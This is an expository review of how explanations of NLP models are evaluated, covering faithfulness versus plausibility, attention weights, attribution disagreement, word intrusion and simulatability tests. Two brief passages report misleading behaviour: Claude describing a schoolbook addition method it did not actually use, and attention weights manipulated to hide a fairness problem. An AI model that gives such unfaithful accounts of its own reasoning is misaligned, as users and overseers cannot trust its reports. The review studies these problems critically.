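# Why evaluations of explanations for NLP models are inconsistent, and why good task performance does not show that a model is interpretable

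## What an explanation of a language model claims

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most NLP systems are now language models, neural networks trained on large collections of text to predict words. A model's answers depend on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, not on rules that people wrote, and the people who trained it cannot tell from those numbers why it gave one answer rather than another. In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 methods for explaining models' answers. They found no consensus on how to measure whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

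An explanation can do well on one test and badly on another. A model can also score highly on questions of grammar or meaning without its workings becoming any easier to understand. Both results are easier to make sense of once we know what each kind of explanation claims, and one short example sentence is enough to show most of the differences.

### How a model completes a sentence

A language model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" grammatically will write "are", not "is". *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the steps that lead to such a word in Pythia-70m, a small public model. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of 512 numbers, for each one. The vector that a model computes for a word or sentence at some stage is the model's representation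 of that word or sentence.

Six layers of computation then add to each token's vector. One part of each layer processes every vector separately. Another part, attention, copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and is the only way information about one token can reach another token's vector. After the last layer, the model compares the final token's vector with a stored vector for each of the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary. The more closely a token's stored vector matches, the higher the probability the model gives that token of coming next.

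The final token here is "cabinet", a singular noun. The model therefore has to carry information about "keys" to the position of "cabinet", where it must outweigh the number (singular or plural) of the nearer noun. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used this sentence to introduce a test of grammatical ability in neural networks. Linguists call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, a noun that stands between subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. A model that copied the number of the most recent noun would write "is". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes experiments in which people also made more agreement errors when the noun in between differed in number from the subject.

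### Forms of explanation

From here on, "explanation" means a statement, in any form, of why a model gave an output or how it computes it. Five forms are common in NLP research, and each would involve a quite different claim about the word "are".

A feature attribution gives each input word a score for its influence on the output. Researchers often display the scores as a heat map over the text. If a model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the scores might be high for "keys" and low or negative for "cabinet", which amounts to a claim that "keys" did more than "cabinet" to produce the verb.

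A rationale is a subset of the input words, perhaps "keys" alone, given as the reason for the output. In *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) expect a good rationale to lead to the same prediction as the full text, so offering a rationale means claiming that its words are enough to produce that prediction.

A free-text explanation is ordinary prose, such as "the verb is plural because 'keys' is plural". The model itself or a separate text generator may write it. Either way, the explanation is a claim that the model produced its output for the stated reason.

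A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as singular or plural, from a model's representations. If it succeeds, the researcher can claim that the representations contain information about that property. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with attribution, which measures what an input word contributed to a prediction. A probe result alone does not show why the model wrote a particular word, such as "are", so it counts as an explanation only in a loose sense.

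An account of an internal mechanism claims the most. It names parts of the model and traces what each passes to the next, from input to output. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) aims to trace such a path in an early OpenAI language model, from the subject's tokens to the correct verb form. Solinsky and Pakhomov offer an account of Pythia-70m that covers sentences built like the one about the keys. In their account, a component at the model's output favours singular verbs by default. Plural nouns carry a marker, and attention passes this signal to the last token, where it suppresses the singular component, so the model produces a plural verb. This account is specific enough to fail a test. If it is right, removing the plural markers from the subject nouns should make the model switch to singular verbs. The model did switch when Solinsky and Pakhomov removed them.

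### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what they call the model's "true reasoning process". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Faithfulness and plausibility do not imply each other, as Lyu and colleagues show with two extreme cases. A copy of every number in the model would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. If someone instead asked people which words they themselves would rely on, and presented their answer as the explanation of the model, readers would find it entirely plausible even though it contained no information about the model.

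*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a less artificial case. Claude can add 36 and 59 and give 95. When a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside the model and found that one path estimated the sum roughly while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined into the answer. Claude's explanation is plausible, and it correctly describes a way to add, but it is unfaithful because the model used a different method. Anthropic suggests that the two differ because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

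The traced account is more faithful but still incomplete, since Anthropic estimates that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. Such incompleteness is one reason Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will diverge from the model on some inputs. They illustrate why the use matters with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is unfaithful, its plausibility makes things worse, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

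Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. Luo and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers tend to write "interpretability" and researchers in human-computer interaction "explainability". Many authors treat the two words as synonyms, some draw fine distinctions between them, and others, according to Lyu and colleagues, use "interpretability" to mean faithfulness. The meaning of "trustworthy" varies even more. Jacovi and Goldberg list it among the names that authors have given to faithfulness, while Luo and colleagues use it for something close to plausibility. In what follows, interpretability and explainability both mean the degree to which people can correctly understand how a model reaches its outputs. This definition excludes the schoolbook story about 36 and 59, because it is incorrect, and the copy of all the model's numbers, because people can't understand the model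 from it.

### Five questions about one answer

Suppose that a model has written "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". We can ask whether the answer is right, whether an observer can tell from the model's internal state if the subject is singular or plural, and which part of the model holds that information. We can also ask which input words the answer depended on, and whether a given explanation satisfies the person who reads it. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

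Correctness is the easiest to check, but many different procedures can produce correct answers. Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word after another, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. It erred in 0.83% of cases. They also trained a version that saw only the nouns, in their original order, without the small words that show which noun is the subject. That version still got around 95% right, because sentences are often short and the subject often stands next to the verb. The difference became clear only when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject. The network with access to whole sentences then erred in 6.5% of cases with singular subjects and 5.4% with plural ones, while the version that saw only common nouns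 erred in 46.4%, not far from guessing. Later language models also do worse when an attractor comes between the subject and the verb. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that this may mean they rely on surface patterns and not on a general rule of agreement.

A single correct "are" is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that GPT-2 handles agreement more easily with plural subjects than with singular ones, regardless of the words between subject and verb. The model may have answered correctly about the keys partly because the subject was plural, so a test should also check whether it follows "The key to the cabinets" with "is".

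To get agreement right, a model must detect the subject's number and store it until the verb, as *Under the Hood* (2018) points out. Researchers can therefore look for that number in the model's internal state, but finding it does not guarantee that the model will choose the right verb. In the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, the main direction of variation among the word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly, but the network still chose the wrong verb in about one case in eighteen when a singular attractor followed a plural subject. Finding the number also does not show that the model uses it; as Lyu and colleagues put it, "what is known" does not imply "what is used". Only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov alter them. One feature pushed the model strongly towards plural verbs when they switched it on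 by hand, but in ordinary operation the model did not use it for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The man that the dog sees".

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) found that a single direction in the late layers governs subject-verb agreement in each of six language models. Given "The key next to the cabinets", one model put the probability of "is" at 0.51 and of "are" at 0.06. When Schiffman flipped the model's internal state along that direction, the probabilities changed to 0.01 and 0.75. This is good evidence that the direction controls the verb. But Schiffman measured it at the last token, where it tracks whichever verb the model prefers, so the measurement alone doesn't show whether the preference came from "key" or from "cabinets". A model may also hold grammatical number in several places. Pythia-70m holds plural information at the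 subject noun, and when a clause follows the noun, the model copies some of that information onto every token in that clause.

One can find which words affected the model's choice of verb by changing them and seeing how its prediction changes. Those words probably include "cabinet". GPT-2 does better when the noun between the subject and the verb has the same number as the subject, so a singular "cabinet" makes the correct plural verb less likely even when the model gets it right. An attribution that gave "cabinet" a sizeable negative score could therefore be faithful, even if it looked odd to someone who knows that, grammatically, the word should not affect the verb.

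Even a correct list of influential words does not show which rule a model follows. A model that depends on "keys" could be following the rule "agree with the subject" or the cruder rule "agree with the first noun". Linzen and colleagues built sentence openings that distinguish the two rules. "The toys of the boy" takes a plural verb, but "The toys that the boy" takes a singular one because the next verb belongs to "boy".

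The explanation "The verb is plural because 'keys' is plural" will satisfy nearly anyone who knows English, whether the network follows the grammar, copies the first noun or guessed correctly by chance. It is little more credible if the model itself wrote it. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They recorded which sentence each model assigned the higher probability and which one it chose when asked directly. Both methods gave mostly correct answers, but they agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's stated choices also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. The study asked models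 for choices, not reasons, but if a model's choice has no special connection to its own probabilities, there is little reason to assume that its reasons for the choice would have one.

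## Reviews of published studies and the missing common standard

Many researchers who introduce an explanation method have shown a few good examples as evidence that it works. In *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) examined 50 papers from the main NLP conferences of the previous seven years. Of these, 32 had no standardised evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of how well some sample explanations matched human intuition. Twelve papers compared explanations with reference data, nine asked people to judge them, and three of these did both. The number of judges ranged from one to 25.

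In an informal evaluation, researchers might show a heat map of the sentence about the keys, with "keys" in dark red, and remark that this makes sense. This checks only whether the explanation is plausible. Many of the papers did not state which quality they were evaluating, so a reader could not tell whether a good result meant that the explanation was faithful or only that it was easy to follow. Danilevsky and colleagues also noticed that many explanations cover only part of the path from input to output. For example, one system for mathematical word problems shows the arithmetic operations that lead to its answer, but not how it derived those operations from the text.

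Researchers in other branches of machine learning had similar habits. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collected 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, about a third of them for text. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the explanations. Anecdotes are weak evidence because, when an explanation looks wrong, an observer cannot tell whether the method has misdescribed the model or the model relies on something irrelevant.

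Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, including correctness (their word for faithfulness), coherence (close to plausibility), the explanation's size, and its stability when the input changes slightly. Even among the 181 papers that measured any of these, 73 measured only one, often coherence, and another 56 measured two. The share of papers that included measurements rose slightly over the period, while the share with user studies stayed near 20%. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025), a review of 65 user studies, still described evaluation as too technical and too little concerned with what users need.

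### Good scores on tests of something else

El Zini and Awad (2022), in *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, found no common way to evaluate methods that explain word vectors, internal states or individual decisions. The main exception they mention is ERASER, a shared benchmark for rationales. They also argue that many existing tests do not measure interpretability.

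Their first case is word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. An ordinary embedding has several hundred dimensions, each active for many unrelated words, so no single dimension means anything to a reader. Some researchers have built sparse embeddings, in which most numbers are zero, hoping that each remaining active dimension would stand for a topic or a grammatical category. The word intrusion test checks whether it does. The experimenter takes the four words that score highest on one dimension, adds a word from the bottom half of the ranking, and asks people to find the intruder. If the dimension has a recognisable meaning, the intruder stands out. Judges picked it correctly about 92% of the time for one sparse embedding and 42% for another, where guessing would give 20%.

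Most studies of embeddings instead measured how well the vectors worked for finding synonyms, completing analogies, tagging parts of speech or detecting sentiment. El Zini and Awad object that such scores reflect the quality of an embedding, not its interpretability. A high score on part-of-speech tagging shows that the vectors contain information about parts of speech, but not which dimension or dimensions hold it.

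Two word embeddings can get identical scores on classification, similarity and synonymy tasks even when only one of them is readable. Suppose that a classifier identifies nouns by computing w · x, where x is a word's vector and w is a list of weights. If we rotate all the word vectors with a matrix R and rotate the weights in the same way, the classifier gives exactly the same answers, because (Rw) · (Rx) = w · x. Rotation also preserves the distances and angles between words, so tests of similarity and synonymy give the same results. But each new dimension is a mixture of the old ones, so a dimension that used to be active only for plural nouns may now be active for nearly everything. Word intrusion would distinguish the two embeddings because it tests one dimension at a time.

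El Zini and Awad make the same argument about recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM. They call some evaluations subjective, citing a study that compared networks with human intuition about nonsensical sentences. The label "subjective" is debatable, since the study also scored the networks on subject-verb agreement, which has a right answer. Other evaluations rely on data that people have annotated with parts of speech, grammatical relations or sentiment. These annotations are reliable enough, but they were made to describe language rather than a network. One type of LSTM, designed to learn more interpretable representations, was tested mainly on dividing up images, which is not a language task.

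They conclude that good performance can imply that a model encodes some aspect of syntax or meaning, but "it cannot directly imply explainability". They say that researchers also need localisation, which means finding where in the model the aspect is encoded, and an analysis of the input in terms of that aspect. In the keys example, this analysis would show that the plural information came from "keys" and led to "are".

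Some of the studies they discuss offer partial explanations. In 2018 Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer trained classifiers on different layers of recurrent networks to predict a word's part of speech and the larger phrases that contained it. Deeper layers held more information about the larger phrases. This finding coarsely localises the information but does not show how a network arrives at it while processing a sentence. Hou and colleagues came closer to analysing the input. They fed many sequences to a trained network, grouped similar internal states into clusters, and recorded which input items moved the network from one cluster to another. A reader can follow a sentence word by word in the resulting diagram.

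El Zini and Awad state their two requirements in a single sentence and set no threshold for either. They do not say whether naming a layer is enough or whether an explanation must name a direction within it, which is much more informative. Even a precise location does not show whether the model uses the information there. For example, Pythia-70m has a plural feature that it does not use across a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov could establish this only by altering the model's internal state, so the requirements should also include intervention.

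El Zini and Awad's proposed remedy also fits poorly with their diagnosis. They want a common framework with well-defined human-labelled datasets, specifying for each task the syntactic or semantic aspect it is meant to explain. This would make results easier to compare, but even if everyone used the same part-of-speech labels, a high score would show only that the model encodes parts of speech.

### Counting methods in research on syntax

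Later research has examined the insides of models more closely but has not settled on a method. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles, dating up to July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. Only 42 of the articles used a benchmark, a shared set of test items. Of these, 29 used BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under test, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself".

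The review classed 140 articles as mechanistic, meaning that they investigated a model's internal workings, and found more than 80 different methods among them. Graichen and colleagues welcome this variety in a young field, but because of it, the groups they formed by method and grammatical phenomenon were too small and too different from one another to combine. Instead, they recorded whether each article's authors reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge, and 79% did. Among 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Both figures may be inflated, because positive results are easier to publish.

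In the review, probes succeeded about equally often for all kinds of grammatical phenomena, although the models' own answers were clearly better for some phenomena than for others. If a successful probe showed that a model could use the information well, probes should succeed more often for the phenomena on which the models answer better. They did not, which supports El Zini and Awad's distinction between encoding and explanation.

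Only 19% of the studies intervened on a model. The other 81% observed models without changing them, so they could not show that a representation affects the output. Probing on its own has become less common. For bidirectional models, which read the text on both sides of a word, the number of such studies fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues link this decline to an influential critique of probing that Yonatan Belinkov published in 2022. Another reason may be that researchers were turning in those years to models that read only from left to right. Probing remains one of the two most frequent techniques in the mechanistic studies.

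### The dispute over attention weights

The lack of a standard has most publicly affected research on attention. When a model processes a token, attention assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, and the weight determines how much information flows from that token. These weights are easy to extract and look good as a heat map, so many researchers presented them as explanations. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*.

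According to El Zini and Awad, Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often failed to correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as those based on gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's vector. They also found quite different sets of attention weights that led to equivalent predictions. Suppose a model gives "keys" most of its attention and predicts "are". If shifting that attention to "cabinet" leaves the prediction unchanged, it is hard to maintain that the model predicted "are" because it attended to "keys".

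The second result counts against attention only if a prediction has a single true explanation. Jain and Wallace asked whether attention was that explanation. Danilevsky and colleagues report that Wiegreffe and Pinter warned against assuming there is only one, and recommended taking into account how much attention weights vary naturally. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted attention as one possible explanation, so in their view a different set of weights may be another explanation of the same prediction and does not refute the first.

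Other researchers used their own definitions. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith repeatedly set the largest attention weight to zero, reasoning that the prediction should change if that weight explained it. A group working on medical documents approved of attention because it picked out the most relevant passages, which is closer to a test of plausibility. These tests could all give different results for the same model even if none of the experimenters made a mistake.

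Differing definitions explain only part of the dispute. Vashishth and colleagues, also in 2019, did find that attention correlated with measures of feature importance, so much the same test gave different results on different tasks. In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues showed that they could reduce the attention on words that a model ought not to use, and so hide a fairness problem from anyone relying on the heat map. Even a definition that allows several explanations of one prediction, each emphasising different words, can hardly accept a heat map that conceals a word on which the model depends.

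El Zini and Awad blame much of the controversy on the lack of a unified definition. They conclude that attention weights are easier to interpret than a network's other parameters but do not make a model transparent by themselves.

### When attribution methods disagree

Jain and Wallace's first test assumed that the other measures of importance were a reliable standard. If those measures disagree with each other, attention's failure to match them is little evidence about attention. Michael Neely and colleagues, who later wrote *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), found such disagreement in 2021, when several popular attribution methods and attention ranked the same words differently.

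Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists to find out how much disagreement between explanation methods matters in practice. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees paid little attention to the raw scores, which they thought were not comparable between methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

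Krishna and colleagues built six measures of agreement from these answers. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are also in the same position in both rankings. If one method ranks "keys", "to", "cabinet" and another ranks "cabinet", "to", "The", their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is one third.

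They then trained an LSTM to sort news texts by topic and explained its predictions with six methods. Four use gradients, while LIME and KernelSHAP change the input many times and estimate each word's influence from the results. For the top eleven words, about a quarter of an average text, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. This measure is strict because one extra word near the top of a list pushes every later word out of position. Rank correlation across all the words, which is less sensitive to small shifts, was about 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods but only 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Even with these higher figures, two methods can rank the words in the same text quite differently.

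Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed them such explanations for a model that predicts reoffending. In 86% of their responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they chose a method, KernelSHAP was popular, although nothing in the exercise showed that it was more faithful than the other methods.

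Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful when the methods could all be wrong in the same way. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the input, so we would expect the two to agree whether or not the gradient is faithful. They did agree strongly on the reoffending data. LIME and KernelSHAP both feed the model altered inputs, so they share any errors that such inputs cause. Agreement between a gradient method and LIME would be better evidence, since they have less in common.

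Agreement also depends on choices that have nothing to do with faithfulness. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored whole patches, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to control how much explanation methods disagree when they train a model. Agreement alone does not show whether the resulting model is easier to explain or has only been trained to give the methods matching scores.

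When two explanation methods that claim to measure the same thing contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Often, however, they measure different things. LIME reports the coefficients of a simple model that imitates the network near one input, while SHAP divides the predicted probability among the features. The two methods may rank words in opposite orders and both be correct, so a user who wants to know which words the model relied on must first decide what "relied on" means.

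### Lists of criteria, toolkits and official bodies

Several groups have tried to organize the criteria and metrics used to evaluate explanations. Nauta and colleagues did so with twelve properties. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and places these under seven desired qualities. It also lists 30 earlier reviews, many with their own criteria, and concludes that the field still has no standard evaluation procedure and no consensus on metrics.

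In a review published in January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues name the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA among the bodies that consider explainability a crucial part of trustworthy AI. Despite this support, researchers still had no agreed way to measure explainability when the review appeared.

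Software could in principle set a standard where committees have not, since researchers who use the same code run the same test. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (Le, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) examined 17 toolkits and found 86 evaluation metrics. No toolkit covered more than six of the twelve properties, and five properties, including relevance to the user's needs, had no metric in any toolkit. The toolkits supported text poorly compared with images and tables.

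Le and colleagues also checked whether different toolkits gave the same result for the same metric, infidelity, which treats an attribution as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes. If I is the change to the input x, Φ the list of attribution scores and f the model's output, infidelity is the average of (I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² over many changes. An attribution that correctly predicts every change in the output scores zero. Le and colleagues applied four implementations, each with its default settings, to three explanations of how a model classified one handwritten digit.

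| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

The scores for a single explanation range from 1.21 to 24,780, mainly because each implementation changes the input differently by default. A published infidelity score is therefore meaningless unless the paper also gives the toolkit and its settings. All four implementations ranked the three methods in the same order, so comparisons within one toolkit may still be useful, but this evidence comes from only one image and three methods. The gaps between methods were less consistent. In Captum, Saliency's score is only slightly worse than GradientShap's, while in Quantus it is about 200 times as high.

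## Human judgements of explanations

Explanations are meant for people, so researchers can also test them with people. Participants may rate an explanation, find the odd item in a group that the model treats as similar, or predict what the model will do.

All three tasks would work with the sentence about the keys. In a rating study, participants might see a heat map with "keys" in dark red and judge how well it accounts for "are". Their ratings measure plausibility and have no right answer, unlike responses in the other two tasks. Word intrusion, the usual odd-one-out test, shows whether people recognise what the top words on one dimension of the model's vectors, perhaps "keys", "toys" and "dogs", have in common. In a prediction test, participants would read the explanation and guess whether the model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "is" or "are". Their accuracy shows whether they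 learned anything true about the model's behaviour from the explanation.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) mentions another task with a right answer, in which people use explanations to choose the better of two models. LIME's developers gave this task to non-experts, using one classifier trained on biased data and another trained on a curated set.

### Ratings of real and random highlights

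If people accept false explanations as readily as true ones, their approval is weak evidence that an explanation is true. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, Rahimi and Jain (2022) tested whether people do this, using 56 participants and ten product and restaurant reviews that a language model had classified as positive or negative. In five reviews, they highlighted the five words with the largest gradients, which are the words the prediction was most sensitive to. In the other five, they highlighted random words, excluding the top five. Participants judged whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the model's classification, and earned a point for accepting a real explanation or rejecting a random one.

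The average score was 6.43 out of 10, while someone who accepted everything would have scored 5. Participants accepted about four of the five real explanations, but they also accepted more than half of the random ones. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who have already seen the prediction invent a link between it and whatever words are highlighted. If so, participants may have accepted some of the real explanations for the same reason.

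The real and random highlights appeared on different reviews, so part of the difference in acceptance may come from the reviews. The scoring also assumes that the gradient identifies the words that mattered to the model. If it does not, a participant who rejected a "real" explanation may have been right. Participants judged whether the words suggest the classification, which anyone who can read a review can do without thinking about the model.

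### Finding the intruder

The word intrusion test comes from research on topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into themes. In 2009, Jonathan Chang and colleagues reported in *Reading Tea Leaves* that models that were better at predicting unseen text could have themes that were less meaningful to people. Researchers later applied the test to word embeddings, and *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes it as the de facto evaluation of the interpretability of embeddings.

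In a word intrusion test, the experimenter takes the top four or five words on a dimension and adds an intruder, a word that ranks low on that dimension. In most versions the intruder must also be in the top 10% on some other dimension, which excludes words with low values everywhere. Several judges, usually three, then try to pick the intruder from the shuffled list. Precision is the percentage of dimensions for which the judges, normally by majority, choose the real intruder.

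One item from a test of NNSE, an early sparse embedding, consisted of "bathroom", "closet", "attic", "balcony", "toilet" and the intruder, "quickly". The other words are all parts of a house, but "quickly" is also the only adverb, so a judge could have picked it even if the five nouns had been unrelated. A correct answer therefore shows that the top words share something the intruder lacks, but not what they share. *Word Equations* (2020) tested a stricter kind of readability by giving some judges a label for the dimension as a hint. The hints made judges significantly more accurate (p = 0.040), which suggests that the labels described the dimensions at least roughly.

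In practice, the word intrusion test also separates embeddings that perform about equally well on a language task. *SPINE* (2017) compares word2vec, a widely used dense embedding, with two sparse embeddings made from it, SPOWV and SPINE. Sentiment classifiers were right 73.5% of the time with word2vec, 74.0% with SPOWV and 72.7% with SPINE. On word intrusion, the embeddings scored 26%, 42% and 75% respectively. The sentiment scores don't show that people can make sense of most SPINE dimensions but hardly any of word2vec's.

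### Four figures from three experiments

El Zini and Awad list the precision of four sparse embeddings side by side. The conditions behind the figures were not the same.

| Embedding | Precision | Words per item | Precision by guessing | Dimensions in the embedding | Precision of dense vectors in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSE | 92.33% | 6 | 17% | 300 | 46.33% |
| SPOWV | 41.75% | 5 | 20% | 1,000 | 26.08% |
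| SPINE | 74.83% | 5 | 20% | 1,000 | 26.08% |
| Word2Sense | 75.3% | 5 | 20% | 2,250 | not retested |

Only SPOWV and SPINE were in the same experiment, which used 300 random dimensions of each embedding and the majority vote of three crowd workers, people paid for small online tasks. *Word2Sense* followed the same procedure with its own judges and copied the other scores from *SPINE*. However, it counted an item as a failure when all three judges gave different answers, while the earlier experiment had picked one of the three answers at random. This happened on 9% of SPINE's items, so the random picks may have added up to three points to its score. The half-point gap between SPINE and Word2Sense is therefore not evidence that either is more interpretable.

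NNSE's lead is also doubtful. Its 92.33% is the best result from three embedding sizes, and the other two scored 85.67% and 72%. The dense vectors in NNSE's experiment did much better than word2vec did in SPINE's, even though NNSE's items had six words, which made guessing slightly harder. The vocabulary or the judges may have made those items easier. NNSE beat the dense vectors by 46 points and SPINE beat word2vec by 49, so by this rough measure the two methods are about level.

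SPOWV's figure is the most questionable. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), the paper that introduced it, had reported 71%, against 57% for dense vectors. That test took from each of four embeddings the 25 dimensions on which words varied most, and averaged the judges' individual scores instead of taking a majority vote. With random dimensions, SPOWV scored 41.75% when built from word2vec and 28.18% when built from GloVe, another dense embedding. The settings may also have favoured SPINE. SPINE's developers tuned it with an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words fit together, while SPOWV ran with its recommended settings, which had been chosen for a word similarity task.

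One method's scores ranged from 28% to 71%, so ranking methods by scores from different experiments is almost useless. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, and in all of these experiments the sparse vectors scored higher than the dense ones.

### A substitute based on distances

*Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning* (2016) calls human word intrusion tests "arduous, costly, and subjective" and replaces the judges with a calculation. If a dimension is coherent, its top words should be close together in the embedding and far from the intruder. For each dimension, InterDist is the average distance from the intruder to the top five words, and IntraDist is the average distance between those five words. The embedding's score, DistRatio, is the average of InterDist / IntraDist over all dimensions.

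Three dense embeddings scored between 1.07 and 1.12 on this ratio. The sparse embeddings scored higher, as they had in the human tests: 1.24 for the method behind SPOWV, 1.39 for the paper's new embedding, and 1.55 for NNSE. But the developers did not compare the ratio with human answers on the same items. All the distances come from the embedding under test, so the ratio contains no information about what people recognise.

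Sparsity alone can also raise the ratio. Suppose five top words share only a high value a on the chosen dimension, where the intruder has zero. If all six words are a distance D apart on the other dimensions, the top words are D from each other and √(D² + a²) from the intruder. When a equals D, the ratio is √2, or about 1.41, even though a person could find the intruder only by luck. A single dimension can account for that much of the distance only if words have few active dimensions, as in a sparse embedding.

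### Predicting what the model will do

The word intrusion task measures whether people can tell what a dimension represents, but not whether this helps them understand a particular output. Prediction tests come closer to measuring that understanding. They measure simulatability, the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two kinds of simulation, forward and counterfactual, which Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the model's output, and they predict its output for an altered input.

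The altered input makes the test harder. An explanation such as "the verb is plural because 'keys' is plural" reveals the output it explains, so it would help anyone predict "are" for the original input. A participant has to apply the explanation to a new case to predict what follows "The key to the cabinets". They will say "is" if they have learned that the model matches the verb to the subject, and "are" if they have learned that it matches the verb to the nearest noun. For comparison, participants also need to make predictions without explanations, because English speakers could predict most of a good model's verbs by choosing the correct ones.

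Hase and Bansal made this comparison in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which they describe as the first set of experiments to fully isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. They tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and found a clear improvement in only two cases. LIME helped people predict a model's outputs on tabular data, and their own method, Prototype, helped in counterfactual tests. None of the five clearly helped with forward prediction on text. Participants also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

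In Hase and Bansal's experiments, explanations that people rated highly were no more likely to be useful than others. This is stronger evidence against ratings than the survey with random highlights, which showed that people accept bad explanations but left open whether careful researchers could use ratings to choose among good ones.

More recent work has extended prediction tests to models that write longer answers. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Limpijankit and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. One possible reason is that an explanation can convey a procedure that also applies to the next case, whereas people can infer little about which other facts a model has stored from knowing one of them.

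Some prediction studies are too small to support firm conclusions. *InterroLang* (2023), which presents a system for asking questions about a model in conversation, had six participants, including four of the paper's authors. For each of nine examples, each participant asked for explanations until they were ready to guess the model's output, then marked each explanation as helpful or unhelpful. Recording both guesses and ratings is a good design because researchers can compare them. But the participants who built the system may have relied on knowledge of it that the explanations didn't provide.

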